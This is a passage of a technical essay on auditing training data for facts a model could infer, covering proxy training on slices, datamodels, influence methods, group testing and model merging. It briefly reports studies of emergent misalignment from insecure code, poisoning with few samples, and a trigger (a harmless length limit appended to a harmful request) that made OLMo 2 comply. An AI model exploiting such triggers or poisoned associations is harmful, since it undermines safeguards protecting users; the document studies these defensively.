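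Gradients can connect documents that sorting by topic would separate. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined models that had learned to write insecure code and then started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The method is fast enough for large collections, processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. But both models had already undergone the fine-tuning that caused the behaviour, whereas an auditor wants to group the documents before anyone trains on them.

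The best evidence that gradients can find scattered hints comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the relevant construction. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a model's answers would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, set aside those that showed the phenomenon directly, and selected the top 60,000 of the rest. They then retrained small models without those 60,000 sentences. In every case, accuracy on the phenomenon fell further than after removing a matched random group, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that BM25 had selected for word overlap lowered accuracy less. Gradients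 therefore selected a better slice than BM25 when the evidence shared structure but not vocabulary, whereas Yu and colleagues found the reverse for facts with unique names.

Gradient methods can miss most of the relevant documents when many teach the same fact, which matters a great deal for aggregate content. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced its recall almost to zero. The methods did poorly partly because they averaged over whole documents, although only a few words in each carried the fact. Scoring only the most relevant words and changing the formula for the gradient raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Finding a few hundred flips or distances is probably harder,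 because a single one doesn't teach the fact on its own, as each document in these experiments did.

Influence functions also score documents one at a time, and leaving out one of 400 distances changes almost nothing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss redundant evidence, where only removing the whole group has a measurable effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods by training models with and without the documents that carry a given property. The top-ranked documents were relevant on average but often lacked the property. The test also requires that specific documents carry the property, rather than it emerging from interactions between documents, so it excludes aggregate content.

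### How thin the evidence can get

The damage from a bad cut is easiest to calculate for coins. An appendix to *Connecting the Dots* shows where the minimum of 122 flips for telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin comes from. An ideal observer knows that the two biases are equally likely, counts the heads H in n flips, and answers 0.8 if H reaches a threshold τ. The chance of an error is

½ P(H ≥ τ | bias 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | bias 0.8),

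where H follows a binomial distribution. The best threshold is about 75% heads. The error first drops below 10% at 122 flips and below 5% at 200.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,220 flips of one coin, ten times the minimum, and the auditor divides its documents at random among 20 slices. Each slice gets about 61 flips, so the threshold is 46 heads. A 0.7 coin reaches that threshold about 22% of the time and a 0.8 coin falls short of it about 15% of the time, for an average error of 18%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of slices.

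| Random slices | Flips per slice | Ideal observer's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,220 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 244 | 3% |
| 10 | 122 | 10% |
| 20 | 61 | 18% |
| 100 | 12 | 35% |

At 100 slices the observer errs about a third of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The whole corpus settles the question almost beyond doubt, yet no single slice comes close. (Combining the results of many slices can recover some of the loss.)

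These are best-case results, because a fine-tuned model is not an ideal observer. The models in Coins made their four passes over 1,500 rows per coin, about twelve times the minimum. Those rows were also cleaner evidence than real flips, because the researchers fixed the exact proportion of heads. Other tasks used more data, such as about 5,000 relevant documents for a typical question in Functions. The researchers left finding the smallest number that would work to future research, and nobody appears to have done it since.

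An auditor therefore can't tell how finely to divide the corpus. If a proxy needed only 122 flips to infer the bias, splitting the example corpus into ten random slices would be safe. If it needed 1,500, it would miss the bias even when trained on the whole corpus. The Coins results show that 1,500 flips can be enough, but they don't show that fewer would fail.

### When the slice is too large

Large slices avoid this thinning, but the relevant documents may then be a tiny share of the proxy's training data. With 128 equal clusters, each slice of the 100-million-document corpus would hold about 780,000 documents. Even if all 400 distances fell into the same slice, they would account for only about one document in 2,000.

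It is uncertain how much irrelevant documents would hurt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a model learned a planted association depended mainly on the number of relevant documents, not their share of the data. This suggests that irrelevant documents do little harm in themselves, but it may not hold for aggregate content, where each document contributes only a faint hint. *Connecting the Dots* notes that irrelevant documents could make the inference harder in real training data, but that the greater variety of such data could make it easier.

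Small proxies have less capacity for irrelevant material. An adapter that can learn 2,000 delivery records may not be able to learn 780,000 mixed documents, and raising its rank risks damaging the proxy's general knowledge.

A positive result from a very large slice is also hard to use. If the proxy outputs "Cairo", the auditor still has to find the 400 documents responsible. The obvious method is to halve the slice repeatedly and retrain on each half. Random halves would hold about 200 of those documents, then 100, then 50. Eventually, neither half has enough of them for the proxy to output "Cairo", and the auditor can't narrow the search below tens of thousands of documents.

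### The circularity objection

The slices that work best for Depot 4471 are documents collected by name or by influence, but choosing them takes knowledge the auditor may not have. Collecting by name requires picking this depot out of millions of names and codes, and collecting by influence requires supplying a question about it. The method therefore looks circular, because the auditor must already suspect the inference to gather the right documents.

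One option is to partition the corpus several times in different ways, so that documents separated by one partition may land together in another. Repeated random partitions help with small sets of documents, but slowly. Ten independent partitions into 20 slices would have a 40% chance of putting the two documents about the depot manager in the same slice at least once. Raising that chance to 90% would take 45 partitions, or 900 slices, and for three documents it would take 920 partitions. Random repetition doesn't help with the 1,220 flips, because every slice of every partition still holds about 61 of them.

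Partitions by source, date, topic and name work better together because each misses different kinds of evidence. A more basic reason to let slices overlap is that the same document can be evidence for several latents, and a single partition can serve only one of them. In the grammar experiments, the 60,000-sentence sets for two phenomena in the same category shared 11.7% of their sentences on average, and sets from different categories shared 5.8%. Random sets of that size would share about 2.5%. Overlapping slices require more runs and more tests, which worsens the problem of false alarms. All four partitions would still miss evidence that is spread across sources, years and subjects and has no name in common.

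The auditor can also start from a list of feared conclusions, such as the location of a secret site or the identity of an anonymous patient, and build a slice around each. This partly answers the objection, because a developer often knows which conclusions would be harmful without knowing whether the corpus implies them, or through which documents. Dai and colleagues had to name each phenomenon and supply several hundred pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they did not have to guess what the indirect evidence would look like. Reddy and colleagues also started from a set of harmful answers. A language model that reads samples of the corpus could propose more entries, but this approach does not cover conclusions missing from the list.

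Slices built this way can also create the inference they are supposed to detect. If a corpus records 1,220 flips of a fair coin and the auditor fears that a model will infer a bias towards heads, the documents that push a model most strongly towards that inference are those that record heads. A proxy trained on the top 122, which all record heads, will infer a heavy bias that the full corpus does not imply. Similarly, picking the documents that most favour Cairo could make a proxy name Cairo for a depot in Amman. The auditor should instead select documents by the size of their influence in either direction, or build rival slices for Baghdad and Amman by the same procedure and check whether Cairo still stands out.

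### Clusters found without supervision

The most direct reply to the objection is to derive the groups from the data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, AllenAI, has published its training data and intermediate versions. They studied its preference training, which makes the accepted response to a prompt more likely and the rejected one less likely. The data contained 378,341 prompts, each with one accepted and one rejected response. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

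Xiao and Aranguri wanted to find out what this stage had changed without deciding in advance what to look for. They drew prompts at random from real users' conversations and gave them to the models from before and after the stage. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the earlier model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector representing the change in behaviour. They did the same for a random sample of the training pairs, subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one. This gives the direction in which each pair pushes the model.

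They then computed the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, between every change and every pair. This produced a table with prompts as rows and training pairs as columns. They reordered the rows and columns with a standard clustering method to put similar ones side by side, then inspected the blocks that appeared. One block linked answers with more bold type to training pairs that favoured bold type. In another, the later model gave longer replies to greetings, and the matching pairs favoured wordiness. In a third, the later model complied with harmful requests that the earlier one had refused, and the matching pairs had a harmful answer marked as accepted and a refusal as rejected. The same blocks appeared in other random samples.

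The third block led to a behaviour nobody had planted. OLMo 2 usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 such prompts, the seven-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time after preference training and almost never before it. The 32-billion-parameter version did so about 25% of the time.

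To find the data responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and averaged their change vectors into a single "probing vector". They ranked all the training pairs by similarity to it, which cost about $30 in computing, then repeated the preference training on altered versions of the data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.86%. Switching the labels on those pairs, so that the rejected response became the accepted one, cut it by 78%, to 1.66%, though mathematics scores fell by about four points. Removing all the data from four of the twenty source models cut it the most, by 85%, to 1.17%.

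The comparisons with random changes make some of these figures less impressive. Removing 30,000 random pairs left the rate at 6.67%, so most of the 63% reduction came from the ranking. But switching 30,000 random labels, with no ranking, lowered the rate to 4.96%, a 35% reduction. The 85% reduction came from a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately. With the averaged vector, removing four source models reduced the rate by 69%. Those cuts were also far bigger, since the four models behind the 85% reduction had written the accepted response in about 93,000 pairs, a quarter of the data. The researchers report no run without four randomly chosen source models. Such a run would be informative, because a language model judging toxicity picked four entirely different source models, and removing those reduced the rate by 60%.

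The case is an encouraging but incomplete answer to the circularity objection. The clusters revealed a harmful behaviour that the researchers had not specified, and the same procedure found another in OLMo 3, a greater willingness to play harmful roles. Harmful answers to the prompts in that cluster rose from 39.3% to 70.0% over preference training. But people still had to read the clusters and decide which ones mattered, and Xiao and Aranguri leave automating that step to future work. The evidence was also easier to group than aggregate content would be, because many of the responsible pairs were plainly harmful on their own. The toxicity judge rated responses one pair at a time, and removing its top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.61%, close to the result for the probing vector.

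The procedure also needs a model that has already trained on the data. To get one before the main training run, an auditor could train one proxy on a sample of the whole corpus, then cluster the changes in its answers. Ordinary documents have no rejected response to subtract, so the auditor would have to represent each one differently, perhaps by its gradient. The choice of prompts would be harder to fix, because bold type and compliance with harmful requests show up in a random sample of users' conversations, but hardly any user would ask about Depot 4471.

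## Combining many runs: ablations and datamodels

The evidence for one latent may be spread across several slices, however an auditor divides the corpus. The auditor then has to compare many proxies, and what the comparison can reveal depends on which slices each proxy trained on.

The simplest design trains one proxy on each slice alone, as in the depot example, to show what a proxy can learn from it. The leave-one-out design, a form of ablation, trains one proxy on the whole corpus and then, for each slice, another on everything except that slice. Comparing the two shows how removing the slice changes what a proxy learns. The random-subset design trains each proxy on a random selection of slices, often half of them. The auditor then estimates a slice's effect by comparing the runs that included it with those that didn't.

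Training on single slices can be enough if every slice moves its proxy a little. When 1,220 coin flips were spread over 20 random slices, an ideal observer of one slice got the bias wrong 18% of the time. A majority vote of 20 such observers would be wrong well under 1% of the time. But voting doesn't help if a proxy shows no effect until it is trained on much more evidence than one slice contains. Leave-one-out runs have the opposite weakness, because removing one slice changes nothing if the remaining slices are sufficient. With random subsets, some runs should fall close to the point where adding one more slice changes the result.

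### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) turned the random-subset design into a general method for predicting a model's output from the contents of its training set. The paper studied image classifiers, but an auditor could apply the same steps to slices and probes.

The auditor first fixes a probe, such as the multiple-choice question about Depot 4471, and the fraction α of slices that each run will include. For run i, the auditor draws a random subset of that size, trains a proxy on it and records the output yᵢ, for example the log-odds of Cairo. A vector zᵢ lists what went in, with a 1 for every included slice and a 0 for every other. After m runs, the auditor chooses an intercept θ₀ and one weight θⱼ per slice to minimise

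(1/m) Σᵢ (θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼzᵢⱼ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second part penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes sense if most slices are irrelevant to the probe. The auditor picks λ by testing the fit on held-out runs. The resulting function, called a datamodel, can predict the output for combinations of slices that no proxy was trained on. Its weight θⱼ estimates how much slice j adds to the output on average. The auditor can run every probe on the same proxies, so each new probe requires another regression but no more training.

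Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training images. As the output, they recorded how far the network's score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. Each actual output was an average over 100 networks trained on the same half, so a single run would have been less predictable. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

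The weights also showed which training images a prediction depended on. Ilyas and colleagues estimated from a sample of 300 test images that, for about half of the test set, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) would make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average.

Surprisingly, a weighted sum can predict the outcome of training a deep network, and the researchers said they had very little justification for expecting this. But the most heavily weighted training images usually looked like the test image, so each was plausibly useful by itself. Predicting the effect of documents that reveal something only in combination is much harder.

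### Estimating the weights from gradients

Hundreds of thousands of runs are out of the question for most language models, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate each example's effect from one trained model or a handful. To compare such methods, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score. The researcher draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output f(Sⱼ). The method under test gives every training example i a score τᵢ, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two lists,

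ρ( {f(Sⱼ)}, {Σ τᵢ over i in Sⱼ} ).

A score of 1 means the method puts all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the true one. The score measures only order, so a method could score 1 and still get the size of every effect wrong.

Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used for grammar, are the oldest of the gradient methods. They score a training example as

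τᵢ = ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ\*),

where θ\* stands for the trained model's weights, zᵢ here is training example i, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on that example. Reading from the right, ∇L is the example's pull on the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse converts the pull into the distance the weights would actually move. The gradient ∇f then converts that movement into a change in the answer.

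TRAK approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, where a good formula already exists for the effect of removing one example. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection to keep the computation manageable. Park and colleagues report that TRAK could match datamodels on CIFAR-10 and a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

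These methods do worse on other problems. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, tested several of them on a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. For a quadratic formula, the linear datamodeling score was 0.01 for influence functions, 0.28 for TRAK, and 0.44 for a linear datamodel fitted to subset outcomes.

The wording of the probe can also distort gradient-based scores. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that scores computed for a single question tend to be higher for training examples that resemble it only superficially. They replaced the gradient of the answer with the gradient of a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". They then used the scores to filter four data sets that make models broadly harmful, and retrained models on the filtered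 data. Filtering with these scores changed the harmful trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did, and took about the same amount of compute. An auditor could similarly score slices by their effect on the proxy's representation of Egypt, but only if they already suspected Egypt.

Like the leave-one-out design, influence functions and TRAK handle redundant evidence poorly, because they estimate how a small change to the data would affect a model trained on all of it. Zhang and colleagues proved that influence functions approximately agree with the weights of a linear datamodel when the parts of the training data hardly interact, but the two can differ considerably when the parts interact strongly.

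### Any six slices out of ten

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 slices, ten of which contain evidence about Depot 4471, and a proxy names Cairo if and only if it has trained on at least six of those ten. No single slice is enough, so if we train 1,000 proxies on one slice each, they all fail the probe. Leaving out one slice still leaves at least nine with evidence, so if we instead train 1,000 leave-one-out proxies, they all name Cairo. Neither design indicates which slices are responsible.

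Now let each proxy train on a random half of the slices. One of the evidence slices makes the difference exactly when five of the other nine are present. If each slice has an independent 50% chance of inclusion, which is nearly accurate with 1,000 slices, the probability of this is

C(9,5)/2⁹ = 126/512 ≈ 24.6%.

Proxies that trained on the slice name Cairo 50.0% of the time, and those that didn't name it 25.4% of the time.

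With m runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.94/√m. For 150 runs it is 7.7 percentage points, so the expected difference is slightly more than three standard errors. Those 150 runs test all 1,000 slices at once, since every run includes about half of them. If the cut-off is three standard errors, the auditor would miss about four of the ten evidence slices, because chance would push their measured differences below it, and would wrongly flag one or two of the other 990. Catching nine out of ten on average would take about 270 runs.

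The result depends heavily on the fraction of slices in each run. Ilyas and colleagues argue that small subsets are better at revealing large groups of interchangeable examples, because a large subset nearly always contains enough of them to produce the prediction. Large subsets are better when a prediction depends on a few particular examples. The table shows how sharp this effect can be by repeating the calculation for other thresholds and fractions. It gives the number of percentage points that one evidence slice adds to the chance that the proxy names Cairo.

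| Evidence slices needed | Runs with 20% of slices | Runs with 50% | Runs with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 10 | 30.2 | 1.8 | under 0.1 |
| Any 6 of 10 | 1.7 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Any 9 of 10 | under 0.1 | 1.8 | 38.7 |

An auditor who doesn't know how much evidence the inference needs would have to try training on several fractions of the corpus, from 0.1% (one slice alone) to 99.9% (all but one slice).

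Real proxies probably don't have such a sharp threshold. If the probability of Cairo rises gradually as evidence accumulates, a slice's effect will show up over a wider range of fractions.

### Where a linear fit goes wrong

A linear datamodel can identify the ten evidence slices and still describe their joint effect badly. Fitted to unlimited half-subset runs in this example, it would explain about 64% of the variance, but it would predict a 161% chance of naming Cairo with all ten slices and a −85% chance with none. More importantly for a developer, it would predict that deleting one evidence slice from the full corpus lowers the chance by 25 points, when the chance actually stays the same until five are deleted.

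A linear fit can assign zero weight to slices that affect the inference. Suppose either of two slices alone makes a proxy name Cairo, but they contradict each other, so a proxy trained on both does not. If each slice is included in half of the runs, independently of the other, the proxy names Cairo in half of the runs with the first slice and half of the runs without it. The same is true of the second slice, so both weights are zero however many runs the auditor adds. The same problem occurs with more slices if the inference appears only when an odd number of them are present.

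Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved exactly what a linear datamodel leaves out. Let xᵢ be +1 if slice i is present and −1 if it is absent. For random half-subsets, any output can then be written as

f(x) = Σ_S c_S ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

with one coefficient c_S for each group S of slices. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the coefficients of single slices. Its mean squared error is the sum of c_S² over all groups of two or more. Under parity, the only coefficient besides the constant belongs to the group of all the slices involved, so the linear part is empty.

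Changing the fraction α of slices included in each run helps if the group is small. When k slices combine by parity, including one of them changes the chance of the inference by (1 − 2α)ᵏ⁻¹ on average. If each run includes a quarter of the slices, that change is 50 percentage points for a group of two, but only 0.2 points for a group of ten.

### Interaction terms and nonlinear surrogates

Adding a term θⱼₖzⱼzₖ for every pair of slices lets the effect of one slice depend on whether the other is present, but 1,000 slices have 499,500 pairs. The pair effects can also be much smaller than the single-slice effects. In the six-of-ten example, including two evidence slices together adds only 5.5 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate average effects, and detecting that at three standard errors would take about 10,000 runs. It is usually better to screen for single-slice effects first,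 then fit interactions only among the slices that pass.

Such a screen relies on complicated interactions leaving a trace in simpler ones. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that they often do when they studied how combinations of words or image patches in an input affect a model's output. When they removed one member from one of the strongest interactions, the remaining group was also among the strongest over 80% of the time on average. Their method fits boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, because such trees are good at building complex interactions out of simpler effects. Applied to CIFAR-10 training images, the method found redundant images with much the same information, and images from different classes that helped a classifier only in combination. Parity is the bad case for this method because it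 leaves no trace in simpler interactions, and Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on interactions of this kind. The 80% figure is for parts of inputs and may not hold for slices of training data.

Zhang and colleagues' kernel surrogate predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs of earlier runs, rather than from weights on individual slices, and gives more influence to runs with similar subsets. The similarity of two subsets is exp(−γd), where d is the number of slices that are in one but not the other. On the arithmetic tasks, this raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.18 to 0.30 for addition and from 0.44 to 0.52 for the quadratic formula. The gain is useful, but 0.30 is still a weak correlation. Every slice counts equally in d, so ten relevant slices among 1,000 would hardly affect the similarity, and an auditor would probably need to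 screen the slices first. However, in a test with examples in a prompt, the method was about as accurate with 500 items as with 50.

They also avoid training a model on every subset. They approximate the output as a linear function of the change in the weights, compute the gradients once at the starting weights, and solve a small regression for each subset. The average error of the approximation was at most 2.4% across four kinds of task. None of these tasks involved inferring an unstated fact, which may require larger changes to the model.

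A third approach uses the fact that an interaction among many slices can have a short description. "The proxy needs slices A, B, C and D" is a four-way interaction, yet it is just the product of four zeros or ones. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit datamodels of the form

v(z) = Σᵣ ∏ⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

where r runs from 1 to R. For d slices this needs 2dR numbers, whereas a table of all possible outcomes would need 2ᵈ. A second version arranges the slices in a chain and passes a short list of numbers from each one to the next. A chain of this kind could represent the six-of-ten rule exactly by carrying a running count of the evidence slices.

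Heidari and colleagues tested both versions on small transformers that had to carry out three arithmetic steps in a row. Of the 24 groups of training data, some were redundant because they taught the same step, and others taught different steps that the model needed together. These groups could form nearly 17 million subsets. After 1,024 runs, the linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669 and the chain 0.071. The chain also had about half the linear datamodel's error in predicting the effect of removing all the groups that taught one step together, which is the kind of prediction a developer would need when trying to remove an inference from a corpus.

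They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. Their test closest to aggregate content adapts the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which models linked pairs of facts about invented people. In this version the facts were about sport and music, and each run fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a different subset of them. The linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in new runs, and adding pairwise terms did not help (56.5%). A single tensor model explained 66.8%, and a combination of several 73.4%. The results varied by 5 to 11 points between splits of the data, so the single model's lead is modest. It is still encouraging for an auditor, because in this task a language model infers links from its training data.

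### Choosing each run from the results so far

An auditor who has found an inference can choose each new subset based on earlier results. Ilyas and colleagues suggested this as a way to reduce the number of runs but did not try it. It uses the basic idea of group testing, which dates from a 1943 proposal for screening army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory tests a mixture of many blood samples, and a negative result clears everyone with one test.

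As with halving a large slice, splitting a positive group can leave too little evidence in each part. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the evidence found so far in every later run. In the six-of-ten example, the auditor numbers the slices from 1 to 1,000 and searches for the smallest k such that slices 1 to k make the proxy name Cairo. This takes about ten runs if the auditor halves the range each time. Slice k must hold evidence, because the proxy fails without it. The auditor then includes slice k in every run and searches the slices before it in the same way to find a second evidence slice. After six rounds, the slices found are enough to produce Cairo by themselves.

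To find the last four evidence slices, the auditor puts five of the six known slices into every run and leaves out the sixth. Any one further evidence slice is then enough for the model to infer Cairo again, so ordinary group testing works on the remaining slices. The whole search takes a little over 100 runs, and the auditor doesn't need to know the threshold in advance.

The procedure is fragile, though. It assumes that adding slices never destroys the inference. Parity violates this assumption, and a large amount of irrelevant text would too if it obscured the evidence. A single wrong result can also misdirect the rest of the search. If each run is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of 100 correct results in a row is 0.6%. Training five proxies at each step and taking the majority result raises this to about 89%, but then the search takes 500 runs. The random-subset design is less sensitive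 to these errors, because the same error rate only reduces the 25-point effect to 22 points.

Adaptive runs also have to be done in sequence and can trace only one inference at a time, while random-subset runs can be done in parallel and used to test every probe. It therefore seems sensible to use random subsets to find which probes respond to the data at all, and to keep adaptive search for tracing an inference that matters.

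### Merging models instead of training on each subset

An auditor may be able to avoid most of the training runs by merging models. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, trained a separate copy of a model on each part of a corpus. To estimate the effect of training on several parts together, they averaged the weights of the copies trained on those parts. Adding a new part then requires only one new training run, however many combinations it appears in.

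Most of the models had 130 million parameters and were trained on scientific papers or Wikipedia. The researchers compared the averaged models with models trained on the combined data, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On text from other sources, the perplexities of the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.96 for pairs of parts from the scientific papers and 0.95 for triples. When the parts differed in size, cutting them into equal units first and averaging the models trained on those units worked better.

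These correlations are high, but the conditions were favourable. All the copies shared a long first stage of training on 42 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and were then trained separately for a much shorter stage. Na and colleagues don't know how far copies can diverge before averaging stops working. They also measured only perplexity, and a model can predict freight records well without being able to give the depot's location.

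Later work has used merging mainly to choose good training mixtures. *Merge to Mix* (2025) uses it to select data sets for fine-tuning, and *MergeMix* (2026) extends the method to choosing how much of each data set to include. The merged models only approximate models fine-tuned on the corresponding mixtures. In *Merge to Mix*'s image-classification tests, the merged models were 6.3% more accurate on average. This difference matters to an auditor, even though it is an improvement in accuracy, because an auditor wants to know what training on the data would do.

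*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) explains why merging models works. If training on each data set changes the weights only slightly, the sum of the separate changes is close to the change from training on all the data at once. In an audit that averages 500 models, each trained on one slice, each slice's change would shrink to 1/500 of its strength, which could easily hide an inference that depends on six slices. Adding the changes keeps them at full strength, but their total may be too large for the approximation to hold.

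Merging has one advantage over methods that add up a score for each slice, because it could capture interactions between slices. The weight changes add up, but the model's answer is not a linear function of its weights, so a merged proxy could fail to name Cairo with five evidence slices and name it with six. An auditor could train 1,000 adapters, one per slice, and then question tens of thousands of merged combinations without further training, which would be enough to look for interactions between pairs.

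Whether merging would work for aggregate content depends on what each adapter learns alone. If training on 40 distances from Depot 4471 moves the code name slightly towards the model's existing concept of Cairo, merging ten such adapters should strengthen that common direction and partly cancel their errors. If each adapter just memorises its 40 distances, there may be no common direction to strengthen. None of the merging papers tests this. A direct test would be to divide the Locations data among ten adapters, merge them and ask the merged model which city the code name stands for.

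## Whether small models rank training data as large ones do

However an auditor combines the runs, the results only show what the proxy infers, and the developer wants to know what the target model will infer. Developers face a similar gap when they choose training data. They can't afford to train a full-size model on every candidate corpus, so they train small ones and assume that the best corpus for a small model is also the best for a large one. *RegMix* (2024) calls this assumption the rank invariance hypothesis. Researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than anything specific to slice audits, mostly by comparing loss, which here means a model's average error in predicting each word fragment of a test text.

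### Losses across a 175-fold gap in compute

The most encouraging results come from Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. Six were samples of existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown files. Algorithms had selected the other four from web text, three to improve performance and one to harm it. Larger models were trained on more tokens, so the smallest proxy had 19 times fewer parameters than the 760-million-parameter reference model but used about 370 times less compute.

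For each of six test sets, the researchers checked whether the distributions that gave a proxy a low loss also gave the reference model a low loss. They generally did, even for a 57-million-parameter proxy trained with 175 times less compute than the reference model. (An appendix instead gives this proxy 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute.) The smallest proxies did poorly on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

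On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, some small proxies answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated strongly with the reference model's. This supports recording a proxy's probabilities as well as its answers.

The comparison was easier than an audit would be, though. A model trained on Markdown files differs greatly from one trained on books, whereas two parts of a set of freight records may differ only in what a few hundred distances imply. Averaging over a test set also hides disagreements on single examples, and a probe about one depot is more like a single example than an average over thousands. When Khaddaj and colleagues looked at single test examples, the proxy and reference models agreed well on the great majority of HellaSwag examples but less well on SQuAD.

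Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small image classifiers could trace the effects of training data on large ones. They computed TRAK scores from networks of different sizes and used them to predict the largest network's outputs after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the linear datamodeling score, which measures the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the TRAK scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is already a weak correlation, so even the largest network's own scores predicted its outputs poorly. They accept that better attribution methods might depend more on model size.

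A further test used language-model proxies to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. This beat random selection at every proxy size, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Selecting individual documents therefore seems to need a larger proxy than ranking whole distributions does.

### How often a small run picks the better corpus

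A developer usually has to choose between corpora, so a natural measure is how often the small models choose correctly. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, a project led by AllenAI, trained 1,050 models to find out: 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora included well-known web collections and versions of them with different filtering, mixing or removal of duplicates. For every pair of corpora A and B, the researchers compared the small models' scores ŷ with the one-billion-parameter models' scores y on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in the set P that the small models put in the right order:

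(1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)].

Magnusson and colleagues found that models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs drawn from 25 training corpora in the same order as larger models did. Guessing would get half right. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because ranking at one size gets a pair wrong whenever the corpus that is worse for small models is better for large ones. The researchers often saw such crossovers, although they found it hard to separate them from noise.

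The 80% is an average over very different tasks. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could rank corpora with 100,000 times less compute than it takes to train the target model. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished training runs of the target model itself ranked corpora with better than trivial accuracy. This is partly because two corpora can be ranked reliably only if their scores differ by more than scores vary between random seeds.

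Scoring small models by the probability they gave the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, improved the rankings on five of the ten tasks. With such measures, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the target model's compute. But the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text from the relevant field a model was trained on.

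That is useful for choosing a corpus but could mislead an audit, because training on text about freight in the Middle East may raise the probabilities of Cairo, Beirut and Amman together. On those five tasks, the measures that compare the right answer with the wrong ones, as the audit's multiple-choice probe does, caught up only as the proxies' compute approached the target's.

Later work has made small proxies more accurate by changing what they are scored on. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) noticed that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark drifted down with more training, while larger models improved. They instead measured how well a proxy predicted reasoning written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to the words the stronger model was confident about. Proxies with under 100 million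 parameters then ordered 80.8% of the *DataDecide* pairs correctly, averaged over two benchmarks.

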